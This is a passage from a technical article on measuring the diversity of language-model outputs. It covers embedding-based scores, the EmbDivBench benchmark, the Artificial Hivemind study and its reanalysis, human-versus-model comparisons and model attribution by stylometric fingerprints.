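The Vendi Scores follow from the eigenvalues. For Corpus A, these are (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.55 and three of (1 − 0.4)/4 = 0.15. For Corpus B, they are 0.85 and three of 0.05. By this score, Corpus A contains the equivalent of more than three unrelated replies and Corpus B fewer than two. Corpus B's shared template hides its four verdicts from the score, as it did from the phrase counts.

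Graph Entropy gives both corpora the same score because it uses shares of distance, which don't change when every distance is multiplied by the same number. A corpus whose texts are all equally close together therefore scores as high as one whose texts are all equally far apart.

A real embedding model might not produce these cosines. If it placed "dismiss the employee" and "forgive the employee" further apart than "a quiet verbal warning" and "a discreet reprimand", every measure in the table except Graph Entropy would rank Corpus B as more diverse. The formulas only summarize the input similarities, so a developer who wants to measure verdicts needs to check those similarities first.

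### EmbDivBench

With so many formulas available, it is worth knowing how each responds when diversity really does change. EmbDivBench, the benchmark that Su and colleagues published in October 2026, tests this for 21 embedding-based measures, which they sort into four families:

- Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance, summarize the distances between pairs.
- Geometry-based measures describe the shape of the cloud of points, for instance its volume.
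- Distribution-based measures, including the Vendi Score and DCScore, describe how the points are distributed.
- Graph-based measures treat the texts as a network joined by distances. Graph Entropy is one. Another is MST Dispersion, the total length of the shortest network that connects all the points.

The same name can refer to different formulas. "Remote-Clique", for example, is the sum of all distances in one paper and their average in another.

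The benchmark has a simulated tier and a natural text tier. The simulated tier consists of random points drawn around category centres, which lie around more widely separated super-category centres. The natural text tier consists of English Wikipedia sentences embedded with MiniLM, where the categories are topics and the super-categories are broader domains. Every dataset has 10,000 items.

For each of variety, balance and disparity, Su and colleagues built a sequence of five datasets in which only that property changes. Variety increases from 10 to 50 categories in steps of 10. For balance, the datasets range from one with equal shares to one in which a single category holds half the items and the next four together hold 30 percent. For disparity, 50 categories belong to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 super-categories, on the assumption that categories spread over more super-categories are further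 apart. A measure gets a rank correlation of 1 if it ranks the five datasets in the right order. They repeated each test with five random seeds and averaged the correlations.

No measure met the criterion for isolating a single property, which was a correlation of at least 0.9 with that property and no more than 0.2, in either direction, with the other two. Every measure that responded strongly to one property also responded to another. A higher Vendi Score could therefore mean that a corpus has more categories, more evenly filled categories or categories that are further apart.

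On the simulated data, six measures reached at least 0.9 on all three properties with little variation between seeds: mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score, Rényi Kernel Entropy (a close relative of the Vendi Score), DCScore, Graph Entropy and Log-Determinant (a volume measure). None did so on the Wikipedia sentences. Log-Determinant fell from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity, and the average correlation of mean pairwise distance fell by about half. Because mean pairwise distance is the most popular of these measures, Su and colleagues explicitly recommend that people stop using it.

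Graph Entropy did best overall, averaging 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.85 for the best geometry-based measure, 0.82 for the best distance-based one and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. This is consistent with Graph Entropy's failure to separate Corpus A from Corpus B, because the benchmark's datasets differ in how their texts cluster, which affects Graph Entropy, and not in whether all the distances shrink together.

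Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy for balance, MST Dispersion or the average distance to the nearest neighbour for variety, and MST Dispersion for disparity, though even the best disparity measures were fairly weak. For a single general score, they suggest Graph Entropy first and the Vendi Score second, which takes about 3 percent as much computing time. Graph Entropy and MST Dispersion are sums over the texts, so they grow with the corpus and are comparable only between samples of equal size.

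### What the benchmark leaves out

A topic label only roughly captures what a sentence means. One of the researchers checked 750 of the Wikipedia sentences and found that 134, or 17.9 percent, were not about their assigned topic. For example, a sentence about where the inventor of a metal detector studied was filed under "Prisons". The error rate was roughly the same at all five levels, so the errors probably weaken the correlations without changing which dataset should rank higher. The disparity labels have another problem, because topics from different domains can be close in meaning, as "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are.

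The benchmark covers single sentences of 100 to 300 characters from English Wikipedia. Alignment data usually consists of longer replies and documents, and it is an open question whether the rankings carry over to them. The benchmark also checks only the order of the datasets, so developers can't use it to judge how large a difference in score matters.

The results depend on the embedding model too. Su and colleagues re-embedded the Wikipedia sentences with two much larger models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct. No measure was perfect with these either, and disparity remained the hardest property. But mean pairwise distance, which was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, did reasonably well on both with Qwen3. With E5, it was strong on balance and weak on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation for disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. A developer who follows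 the recommendations with a different embedding model may therefore get different results from the benchmark's. With a model built to represent writing style, the measures no longer tracked the range of topics, as one would expect.

### Human and model essays

The emb-diversity study (July 2026) shows how much the choice of embedding model can matter for model-written text. Su and colleagues took 826 essays by people and 826 by language models on the same questions, from a corpus made for research on detecting model-written text in education. They scored each set with two embedding models, one for meaning and one for style.

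| Essays and embedding | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, meaning | 0.825 | 89.0 | 5539.1 |
| Models, meaning | 0.824 | 83.8 | 5538.9 |
| People, style | 0.348 | 3.3 | 5369.2 |
| Models, style | 0.089 | 1.57 | 5319.6 |

The human and model essays score nearly the same on meaning, but on style the models' essays have less than half the Vendi Score of the human ones and about a quarter of the mean distance. The meaning and style scores come from different embedding models, so only comparisons between people and models on the same axis make sense. The four Graph Entropy scores look almost equal partly because they are all close to the maximum, which is about 5,547 for 826 texts.

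The result for meaning is weaker evidence than it looks because Su and colleagues kept only one human and one model essay for each question. The distances within each set therefore mostly reflect differences between the questions, which are the same for both sets. If the models always took the most predictable position on every question, the score might hardly change. Testing whether models have a narrower range of positions than people would require several human and several model essays on each question, and a separate score for each question. The style result has less of this problem because a style embedding is supposed to ignore the topic.

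The measured diversity gap between people and models can also depend on how researchers turn embeddings into a score. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ideas by sorting them into categories and by using two embedding methods. One embedding method gave a gap 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the category measures did, while the other gave a smaller gap than any of them. Without an independent figure for the true gap, we can't tell from this comparison which method was right.

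Another test in the emb-diversity study shows how the embedding model determines whether a diversity score measures voices, style or meaning. Su and colleagues divided recordings of the same 327 sentences among two, three, four or five speakers, so that only the voices changed. They used the same formula as in the essay study, but with a model that embeds voices. The Vendi Score rose from 12.6 for two speakers to 26.5 for five. An embedding of the transcripts would have given the same score each time.

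### Topic, stance and values

Text embeddings mostly capture a text's topic and less of the rest of its meaning, such as what it recommends. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, report that sentence embedding models are good at grouping texts on the same topic but struggle to separate opposing views on it. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding differ by two words and have a cosine of 0.96. When one of them is negated, the cosine rises to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and ignores negation.

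Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured how often this happens in a search task by giving an embedding model a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the models in the EmbDivBench checks, 39.7 percent of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Removing the stance word from the instruction changed the cosine with wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. Further training on arguments for and against the same claims cut the error to 2 percent. However, on another dataset the share of arguments that took the requested side but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. Embeddings that capture both topic and stance seem possible with specific training, but a general model can't be relied on to produce them.

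Switching to another general-purpose model may not help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared solutions to mathematics problems and found that cosine distance did not reliably track differences in approach beyond coarse surface differences. This held for all four embedding models tested, two general-purpose and two made for code.

Researchers can also embed the separate opinions in each reply instead of its full text. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses a language model to extract the opinions, then computes alpha and beta diversity from their embeddings. This removes greetings and other padding, which would help with replies that surround a verdict with polite text. It would help little with Corpus B, where each reply is already a single opinion and the similarity comes from the sentence itself.

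Alignment corpora lack an embedding that places replies by the values they express. Neither EmbDivBench nor the emb-diversity study tests one. EmbDivBench covers topic, with a check on style, and the emb-diversity study covers meaning, style, the grammar of languages, and voices. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) does something similar for whole models, turning a model's answers to 242 questionnaire items into a ten-dimensional vector based on a psychological theory of basic human values. But that vector describes the model, so it can't place an individual reply, such as one about an expense claim.

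Researchers could test an embedding of values with the EmbDivBench method, using one set of dataset sequences in which the number of verdicts or values increases while the wording stays equally varied, and another in which only the wording changes. With a suitable embedding, scores would rise along the first kind of sequence and stay flat along the second. Building these datasets would require labeling the verdicts and values, and the 17.9 percent error rate for Wikipedia topics suggests that these labels would need checking too, since values are harder to identify than topics.

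## Counting distinct ideas with clusters and labels

Average distances and Vendi Scores don't measure how many different recommendations a corpus contains. Counting them requires sorting the replies into categories. A program can do this by grouping the replies' embeddings into clusters, or a reader, human or model, can give each reply a label such as "warn" or "dismiss". The two methods have produced different counts on the same model-written texts, and those counts are now part of a dispute about whether language models all give much the same answers.

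### Clustering embeddings

The best-known clustering method is k-means. The user first chooses a number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes cluster. It always returns k clusters, even if the points don't form separate groups.

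One way to choose the number of clusters, k, is to fit a probability model with 1, 2, 3 and more clusters and compare the models using the Bayesian information criterion. The criterion is m ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of points, m is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Extra clusters raise L, but they also raise m. The user picks the k with the lowest score.

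HDBSCAN doesn't need k. It looks for crowded regions separated by sparse ones. It links neighbouring points into a network, then removes the links from longest to shortest, splitting the network into smaller and smaller groups. It keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of link lengths and treats leftover points as noise. The user still has to set a minimum cluster size, which strongly affects the number of clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose criticism of the Artificial Hivemind study is discussed in the first section, ran HDBSCAN on 12 sets of 750 model-written metaphors, one set per topic. They got a median of 32.5 clusters per topic with a minimum size of 5, 11.5 with 15, and 4 with 50.

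Agglomerative clustering starts with every text as its own cluster and keeps merging the two most similar clusters until none are similar enough. In *More Is Not More*, Qiyang Yao stops merging when the average cosine similarity between the closest clusters falls below 0.65. The previous section assumed a similarity of 0.4 between the replies in Corpus A and 0.8 between those in Corpus B. Yao's rule therefore leaves Corpus A as four clusters, though its replies all give the same verdict, and merges Corpus B into one cluster, though its replies give four different verdicts.

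### Labelling by a reader

A reader can label the replies without embeddings by asking the same question of each one, such as "What does this recommend?", and recording the answer. When the replies are labeled by recommendation, Corpus A has one category and Corpus B has four.

Schaeffer and colleagues used labels to count what models compare time to when asked for a metaphor. They labelled 15 replies by hand, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the other 735 in batches. It could create a category whenever a reply fitted none of the existing ones, but it could not merge or rename categories while labelling. The categories were merged afterwards, with a written reason for each merge, which reduced them from 42 to 37. "Scroll" became part of "book", while "ocean" and "tide" stayed separate. Another instance of a language model then relabelled 100 replies without seeing the categories. After the researchers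 matched up synonyms, the main comparison it identified was among the original labels for all 100. Language models also did the other audits, so the checks show that the labels are consistent, but not that people would assign the same ones.

Consistency also doesn't determine how fine the categories should be. A reader who grouped "ocean" and "tide" with "river" would count fewer distinct comparisons, and one who split "river" into kinds of river would count more. The same choice arises with warnings, as discussed in the first section.

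### The effective number of ideas

A plain count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as an idea that appears 600 times. The effective number takes the shares into account:

Effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of category i. Like the effective number of bigrams earlier, the result can be read as a count of equally common categories. Corpus A has one verdict with a share of 1, so its entropy is 0 and its effective number is exp(0) = 1. Corpus B has four verdicts with a share of 1/4 each, so its entropy is ln 4 and its effective number is 4. The earlier set of replies, in which 90 percent recommend a warning, 5 percent dismissal and 5 percent forgiveness, has three distinct verdicts but an effective number of 1.48.

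Unlike the Vendi Score, a score computed from the share of texts a reader gives each label doesn't depend on an embedding model. But it ignores disparity, or how different the labels are from each other, so a corpus split equally among three kinds of warning scores the same as one split equally among dismissal, warning and forgiveness.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked how varied models' answers are when a question has many good answers. They took English queries from a public log of chatbot conversations and used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 open-ended ones, such as requests for a poem or a joke. Three human annotators reviewed each of 100 of these queries, and a majority judged 89 of them open-ended. The researchers had models answer a subset of the queries 50 times each and compared the embeddings of the answers.

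Jiang and colleagues found that answers by the same model to the same query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For answers by different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated queries. The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a query and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if each model had its own way of answering.

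"Artificial Hivemind" found that 25 models' replies to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" formed two clusters, a dominant one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues warn that training data drawn from several models may be much less varied than developers expect, because different models often give similar answers.

### A stricter null baseline

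A null baseline is the score a measure would give if the claimed effect, in this case models repeating the same ideas, were absent. In their September 2026 reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced Jiang and colleagues' baseline of unrelated prompts and got a median cosine of about 0.11. As the first section explained, this baseline is too easy to beat, since one of its pairs might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. A cosine of 0.8 looks like strong evidence of repetition against this baseline because it is higher than 99.95 percent of the pairs.

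They therefore looked for pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a metaphor about a thief who steals hours. For 50 prompts, they clustered the embeddings and took pairs from different clusters. This is partly circular because the same embeddings define the clusters and determine the similarities, so for 15 of the prompts they also had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of 100 replies per prompt from the text alone. The two methods gave similar results.

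| Pairs of replies to the same prompt | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by clustering | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by model labels | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same model, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61% |

For the last row, Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a way of sampling words meant to increase variety. Some of the similarity they measured comes from what replies to the same prompt have in common, including topic, language and rough length. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas are above 0.8, so a cosine of 0.8 does not show that two replies share an idea. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real.

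The stricter baseline consists entirely of model-written replies, so it will be too high if models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike. Replies by one model to different prompts were about as similar as replies by different models to different prompts (0.111 and 0.109), so a model's own style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Testing whether style adds to similarity when the topic is the same would require human replies.

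Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well cosine similarity separates pairs with the same idea from pairs with different ideas. Given one random pair of each kind, the pair with the same idea has the higher cosine about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers also lacked a null baseline. A random draw of 50 from the 1,250 answers would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125, so it would include about 22 of the 25 models on average. The expected count is 1 if models never overlap and about 22 if they are interchangeable, and eight is closer to 1. The 50 most similar answers are not a random draw, so 22 is only a rough guide, but eight is still weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears.

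### One dominant metaphor

For the time metaphor, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new replies from 15 mostly newer models. Jiang and colleagues shared 2,150 replies they had collected from 43 open-weight models. Labels for both sets contradict the claim that the replies form two clusters.

| | 750 new replies | 2,150 original replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that use a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
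| Next most common comparison | sculptor, 18.4% | thief, 4.5% |
| Replies that use weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Different comparisons | 37 | 144 |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a reply can contain several comparisons. One metaphor dominates, and the many others, including weaving, are each rare.

Much of the tail comes from 5 of the 15 models, which often listed several metaphors when asked for one. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 occur only in such lists. Among the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river and the effective number was 1.9. In the original replies, one model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied more than a third of the comparisons, and without it the effective number falls from 7.1 to about 2. Developers who report an effective number therefore need to say how they handled lists.

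The correction hardly makes the models look more varied, because one idea that takes up 80 to 90 percent of replies is narrower than the two clusters Jiang and colleagues wrongly described. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that the replies are diverse, and their objection about the missing human answers still applies.

Clustering does not clearly show how many distinct ideas these replies contain. On the 2,150 original replies, three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters, and some coarse settings returned exactly two. The labels are more useful here because a reader can check them against the text.

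Time is also an unusually narrow topic. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 100 replies on each of 12 topics, had Claude Fable 5 assign one main idea to each reply, and counted only ideas that at least ten replies shared. The most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the replies about time and 23 percent of those about nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 for change to 4.9 for nature. A corpus can therefore look narrow or fairly varied depending on which prompts a researcher shows.

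### Reworded prompts and the number of ideas

Jiang and colleagues concluded that making models' output more varied would require changes in training, partly because min-p sampling hadn't helped much. Schaeffer and colleagues tried changing the prompt, asking 15 models for metaphors on the 12 topics with the plain request and five rewordings of it. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then do something else. Each model wrote 50 replies to every version on every topic.

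All five rewordings raised the embedding scores of the pooled replies. The poet version raised their effective rank the most, from 43.7 to 120.2. The average effective rank within a single model rose by 66 percent, from 17.4 to 28.9, and the effective rank of the models' average positions rose by 26 percent, from 6.5 to 8.1. The poet's replies were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so length can't explain the gain.

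Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the ideas in replies to the plain request, the poet version and the version that asked models to avoid the obvious metaphor, to see whether the higher scores reflected more ideas. The effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain request, 3.99 for the poet version and 3.97 for the third version, but neither increase was statistically significant across the 12 topics (the smallest p-value was 0.39). Among replies that the labeller could place in a category, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

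The rewordings may have changed more than the wording. The labeller counted an idea only if it appeared in at least 10 of the 100 replies, and the share of replies that fitted no such idea rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Those replies may contain many new ideas that occurred once or twice each, or odd variations on old ones, and the labelling method can't distinguish the two. A lower threshold would count rarer ideas, but it would require a bigger sample to tell them from labelling mistakes.

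The replies to the plain request also give a rough estimate of how much diversity comes from using several models instead of one. If every model contributes the same number of replies, Rao's quadratic entropy splits exactly into a part within models and a part between them. The entropy was 0.341 for the pooled replies and 0.191 within models, which leaves 0.150, or 44 percent, between models. Mixing the 15 models therefore widened the spread of the embeddings, but cosine similarity is only a modest guide to ideas, so a good part of the 44 percent could be differences in length and formatting.

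### Human answers to the same prompts

The reanalysis left out the most important comparison, between models and people who answered the same prompts. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in October in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 390 prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three answers by different people. They then had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times.

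The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between answers by the same model, 0.750 between answers by different models and 0.657 between answers by different people. The same-model figure isn't a fair comparison with people, because one person can't answer 50 times afresh. Davey and colleagues include it because many users now consult the same model. For a mixed-source corpus, the relevant comparison is 0.750 against 0.657. Answers by different models were more alike than answers by different people in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque.

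Of the 253 pairs of different models, 245 were more similar than the human average. The other eight all involved one of two very small models whose text was often gibberish outside English. The gibberish lowered the similarity, just as shuffling words improved Self-BLEU in the test of commonsense sentences, so a developer should check quality before treating a high diversity score as a good result.

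This answers part of the objection about the missing baseline. The human answers are to the same prompts, so topic can't explain the gap. The original study and the reanalysis also used this embedding model. The average similarity between two people's answers is 0.657, below the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs of model replies with different ideas. The prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a lower human figure is what one would expect if models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike.

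Length is a bigger problem. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters and repeated the comparison between one model's answers and different people's. With a second embedding model, the gap shrank only from 0.143 to 0.134, and a gap also remained in a measure based on shared four-character strings. However, they didn't run these checks on the comparison between different models. Cutting is also a crude fix, because it compares mostly complete human answers with the openings of much longer model answers.

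Nobody labelled the ideas in these answers either. The study shows that models' answers lie closer together than people's in an embedding space, but not how many different ideas each group had or whether people would choose the river as often as the models did. Counting the ideas in the volunteers' answers would be a good next step, though three people per prompt are too few to estimate how common an idea is.

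*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether models track human legal judgments, reports Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares 200 product ideas from people with 200 from GPT-4. It flattens their embeddings onto a grid of 35 squares, of which the human ideas occupy 20 and the GPT-4 ideas 16. This count is fragile because flattening loses most of the information in an embedding. In the reanalysis, the first two dimensions accounted for only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the metaphors.

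*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* suggests that the narrowing occurs between runs of a model rather than within each run. As people and default models listed more ideas, both reached new categories at almost the same rate, but first ideas varied more across people than across runs of the models. In the ecologists' terms, the models had similar alpha diversity but lower beta diversity. The first ideas of creative personas were less varied than those of ordinary personas. A developer who relies on one generator with many personas should therefore measure variety between personas as well as within each one's output.

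### Extracting opinions before measuring them

In *More Is Not More*, Yao uses DeepSeek v3.2 to extract the opinions in each reply before embedding them. The model lists every statement that someone could agree or disagree with. It leaves out plain facts, step-by-step advice, introductions such as "As a teacher" and empty hedges such as "it's complex".

Yao tested the extractor by running it three times on the same replies, and the resulting sets of opinions had an average overlap of 0.948, where 1 would mean identical sets. Yao also judged 398 extracted opinions by hand and found 98.2 percent to be correct, and a second language model approved 98.4 percent of a larger sample. Switching the extractor to Kimi K2.5 gave rather different lists of opinions for individual replies (average overlap 0.57) but almost the same ranking of the experimental conditions (rank correlation 0.986). The method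 therefore looks better suited to comparing whole corpora than to describing single replies.

These checks mostly test whether the extracted opinions are real, and are less useful for finding opinions the extractor missed. That matters for alignment data, where much of the judgment takes the form of advice. The extractor is instructed to keep claims of the form "We should do X" and to drop commands such as "Start small". If it followed this literally, it would keep all four replies in Corpus B, which begin with "The manager should", and might drop "Give her a quiet verbal warning" from Corpus A. A developer would need to rewrite the instructions so that recommended actions count as opinions however they are phrased.

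Yao used the method to test ways of getting varied opinions from seven chat models on 100 open-ended questions, many of them about politics, ethics or social norms. The baseline was 20 separate answers with no persona. Of the changes that needed little extra computation, the most effective was to give each of the 20 calls a different one-sentence occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." This raised the average distance between opinions for all seven models, for example from 0.598 to 0.666 for DeepSeek.

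Adding a name, age, race, gender and city to an occupation did not reliably raise the score, and on three models it lowered it. Human raters saw no clear difference either. In 84 blind judgments, they rated the occupation-only reply broader 38 percent of the time and the more detailed one broader 29 percent, a difference that could be chance. Much longer biographies raised the score somewhat, but most of the gain came from the first sentence.

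Cluster counts also depend on sample size. With occupation personas, DeepSeek's opinions formed 106.6 clusters per question, down from 114.1 without them, because the model expressed fewer opinions overall. When Yao drew equal-sized samples from each condition, occupations instead raised the count from 59.7 to 79.9. These counts also depend on the similarity threshold, which was 0.65. Without personas, the full set of DeepSeek opinions formed 61 clusters at a threshold of 0.55 and 183 at 0.75.

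Three other simple changes had negligible effects: raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, and mentioning that respondents differ in age, gender, politics and so on. Assigning one of five personality descriptions to each call did help, but only about 37 percent as much as assigning occupations. Occupations and personalities probably help because they give each call a different starting point, whereas a higher temperature or a general instruction is the same in every call. In the metaphor study, however, a single reworded prompt did raise embedding scores, though that study measured whole replies and Yao measured only opinions.

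General-purpose embeddings still have trouble with stance after the opinions are extracted. Yao's clustering could easily put "The employee deserves to lose the job" and "The employee does not deserve to lose the job" in the same cluster. Labelling the extracted opinions by stance would avoid this. Yao also didn't compare the opinions with those of real people, so a wider spread could include views that hardly anyone holds.

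Yao counted the clusters in one set of opinions that had no close match in another set. As a baseline, Yao randomly split the opinions from a single condition in half, and 29 percent of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. Two halves of the same output don't differ meaningfully, so a score of about 29 percent indicates no real difference. Comparing the output at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 gave 25 percent, which is no higher than the baseline. Comparing interviews, in which each persona answered follow-up questions alone, with group discussions gave 79 percent. Developers could use the same test to check whether a second generator adds ideas. If 30 percent of the second model's clusters are missing from the first model's output, the second model has probably added nothing.

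## Identifying which model wrote a text

Another way to find out whether a second generator adds anything is to test whether a program can tell its texts from the first generator's. If the two models wrote interchangeable texts, no program could do better than guessing, and the developer might as well have used only one of them. Researchers use the term attribution for inferring from a text alone which model wrote it. Attribution works very well on recent models, but much of its success comes from differences in wording, so it should be interpreted carefully as a measure of diversity.

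Attribution relies on fingerprints, which are a model's unplanned habits of wording and layout. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from watermarks, which are signals deliberately embedded in a model, its training data or its output. If a corpus has no watermark, fingerprints are the only evidence of its source, and they can show that a source is likely but can't prove it.

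### Training and testing a classifier

The researcher first collects texts known to come from particular models, ideally by giving every model the same prompts. If the prompts differ, a classifier could identify the models by topic, for example because one wrote recipes and another wrote legal advice. A generator that invents its own scenarios may also be recognizable by the topics it chooses most often. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, gave the same prompts to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models in six domains, including news and patents. They aimed for replies of 90 to 220 words and kept a prompt only if every model's reply passed the same filter, so neither the topic nor a large difference in length could reveal which model wrote a text.

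The next step turns each text into numbers, called features. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, traditionally counts function words such as "the", "of" and "although", which people use whatever their topic. Character n-grams, which are runs of a few characters including spaces and punctuation, capture word endings and contractions. Syntax features count sequences of parts of speech. A newer kind of feature, described below, measures how predictable each word is to a separate reference model.

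A classifier then learns which features go with which author. Logistic regression, a simple and common choice, gives every feature a weight for each candidate model, adds up the weighted values and picks the candidate with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights so that the picks match the known authors as often as possible. A neural classifier learns its own features from the text.

The test must use new texts, and preferably new prompts. A classifier trained on Claude's reply to a prompt about a padded expense claim might recognize a second Claude reply to that prompt by its content. Dietrich (2026) measured this effect in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* Four commercial models analysed 55 political statements five times each under the same instructions, and two further models supplied an "unknown" class. The classifier's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses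 and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.996 when training and test texts could discuss the same statement, 0.991 when they could not, and 0.978 on 24 new statements. Remembered content therefore explained almost none of the classifier's success.

The last step is to compare accuracy with chance, which is 1/m for m equally common candidates, or 25 percent for four.

### Which features identify a model

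In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of features for identifying which of eight models, each from a different family, wrote a reply. The models replied to 799 English prompts, and all replies to the same prompt were kept together in either the training set or the test set. Chance accuracy was 12.5 percent. The researchers then removed the replies' opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, and repeated the test.

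| Features | Accuracy on full replies | Accuracy on stripped replies |
|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% |
| Vocabulary statistics and parts of speech | 60.7% | 49.6% |
| Word and character n-grams | 80.1% | 67.8% |
| Embedding of the whole reply | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| All of these together | 81.4% | 67.0% |

Plain n-grams did almost as well as all the features combined, and they were still the best features after the layout was stripped out. Most of the fingerprint is therefore in word choice, though layout helps.

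The embedding did worse than the n-grams partly because embeddings mostly capture topic. For each prompt, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight replies and subtracted that average from each embedding. This removed what the replies had in common, and accuracy rose from 66.0 to 83.8 percent. The method works only if every candidate model has answered the prompt, which is true of many preference datasets before the judge discards replies.

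Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a neural classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). It identified which model wrote a new reply 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. For a separate group of four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent when the prompt asked for at most 100 words, and to 91.4 percent when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Shuffling the words of each reply barely changed accuracy, which again suggests that the classifier relies on word choice. In both groups, the first word or part of a word was enough for about 50 percent accuracy.

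### Fingerprints from identical training data

Models from different companies train on different data, so their texts naturally differ. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, asked whether the differences disappear when the data are the same. They first had six public models continue the first 50 characters of web pages for up to 512 tokens. These models were pretrained to continue text but not trained as assistants. A neural classifier trained on a million texts per model identified which model wrote a text 85.0 percent of the time, and a classifier that used only word frequencies did so 49.2 percent of the time. Chance was 16.7 percent.

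They then trained their own models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. A neural classifier could tell apart three models of different sizes with 55.6 percent accuracy, where chance was 33.3 percent. It still reached 46.1 percent on three models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. When only the initial weights differed, accuracy was 39.9 percent. These differences shrank as training went on, up to a trillion tokens.

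Changing a model's random seed is enough to make its text identifiable, but word frequencies explained nearly all of the difference between seeds. Suzuki and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to cause significant practical problems. Being able to identify which model wrote a text is therefore weak evidence that a corpus contains varied values, because we would not expect a new seed to change the corpus's moral outlook.

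### Books that group by genre or by model

Predictability features describe how a text unfolds rather than which words it contains. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a method called TRACE and tests it on books by ten models. The books averaged 49,000 words, and all the models followed the same process of outlining, drafting and summarizing.

TRACE runs each book through GPT-2, a small, old language model that ranks all possible next tokens by probability at each position. The most likely token has rank 1, while an unlikely one might have rank 5,000. TRACE sorts the ranks into 50 bins and counts how often a token in one bin directly follows a token in another. The resulting 50 by 50 table is the book's fingerprint. A second version replaces the ranks with the entropy of GPT-2's predictions, which measures how uncertain each prediction is. To attribute a new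 book, TRACE finds the known book with the most similar fingerprint and rejects the match if the similarity is too low.

Shetty and colleagues drew two maps of the same books, one from ordinary text embeddings and one from TRACE's entropy fingerprints. The books cluster by genre in the embedding map, with models mixed together, and by model in the TRACE map, with genres mixed together. Embeddings would therefore mostly measure the range of genres in this collection, while TRACE would mostly measure the range of models. Neither map shows whether the books take different moral positions.

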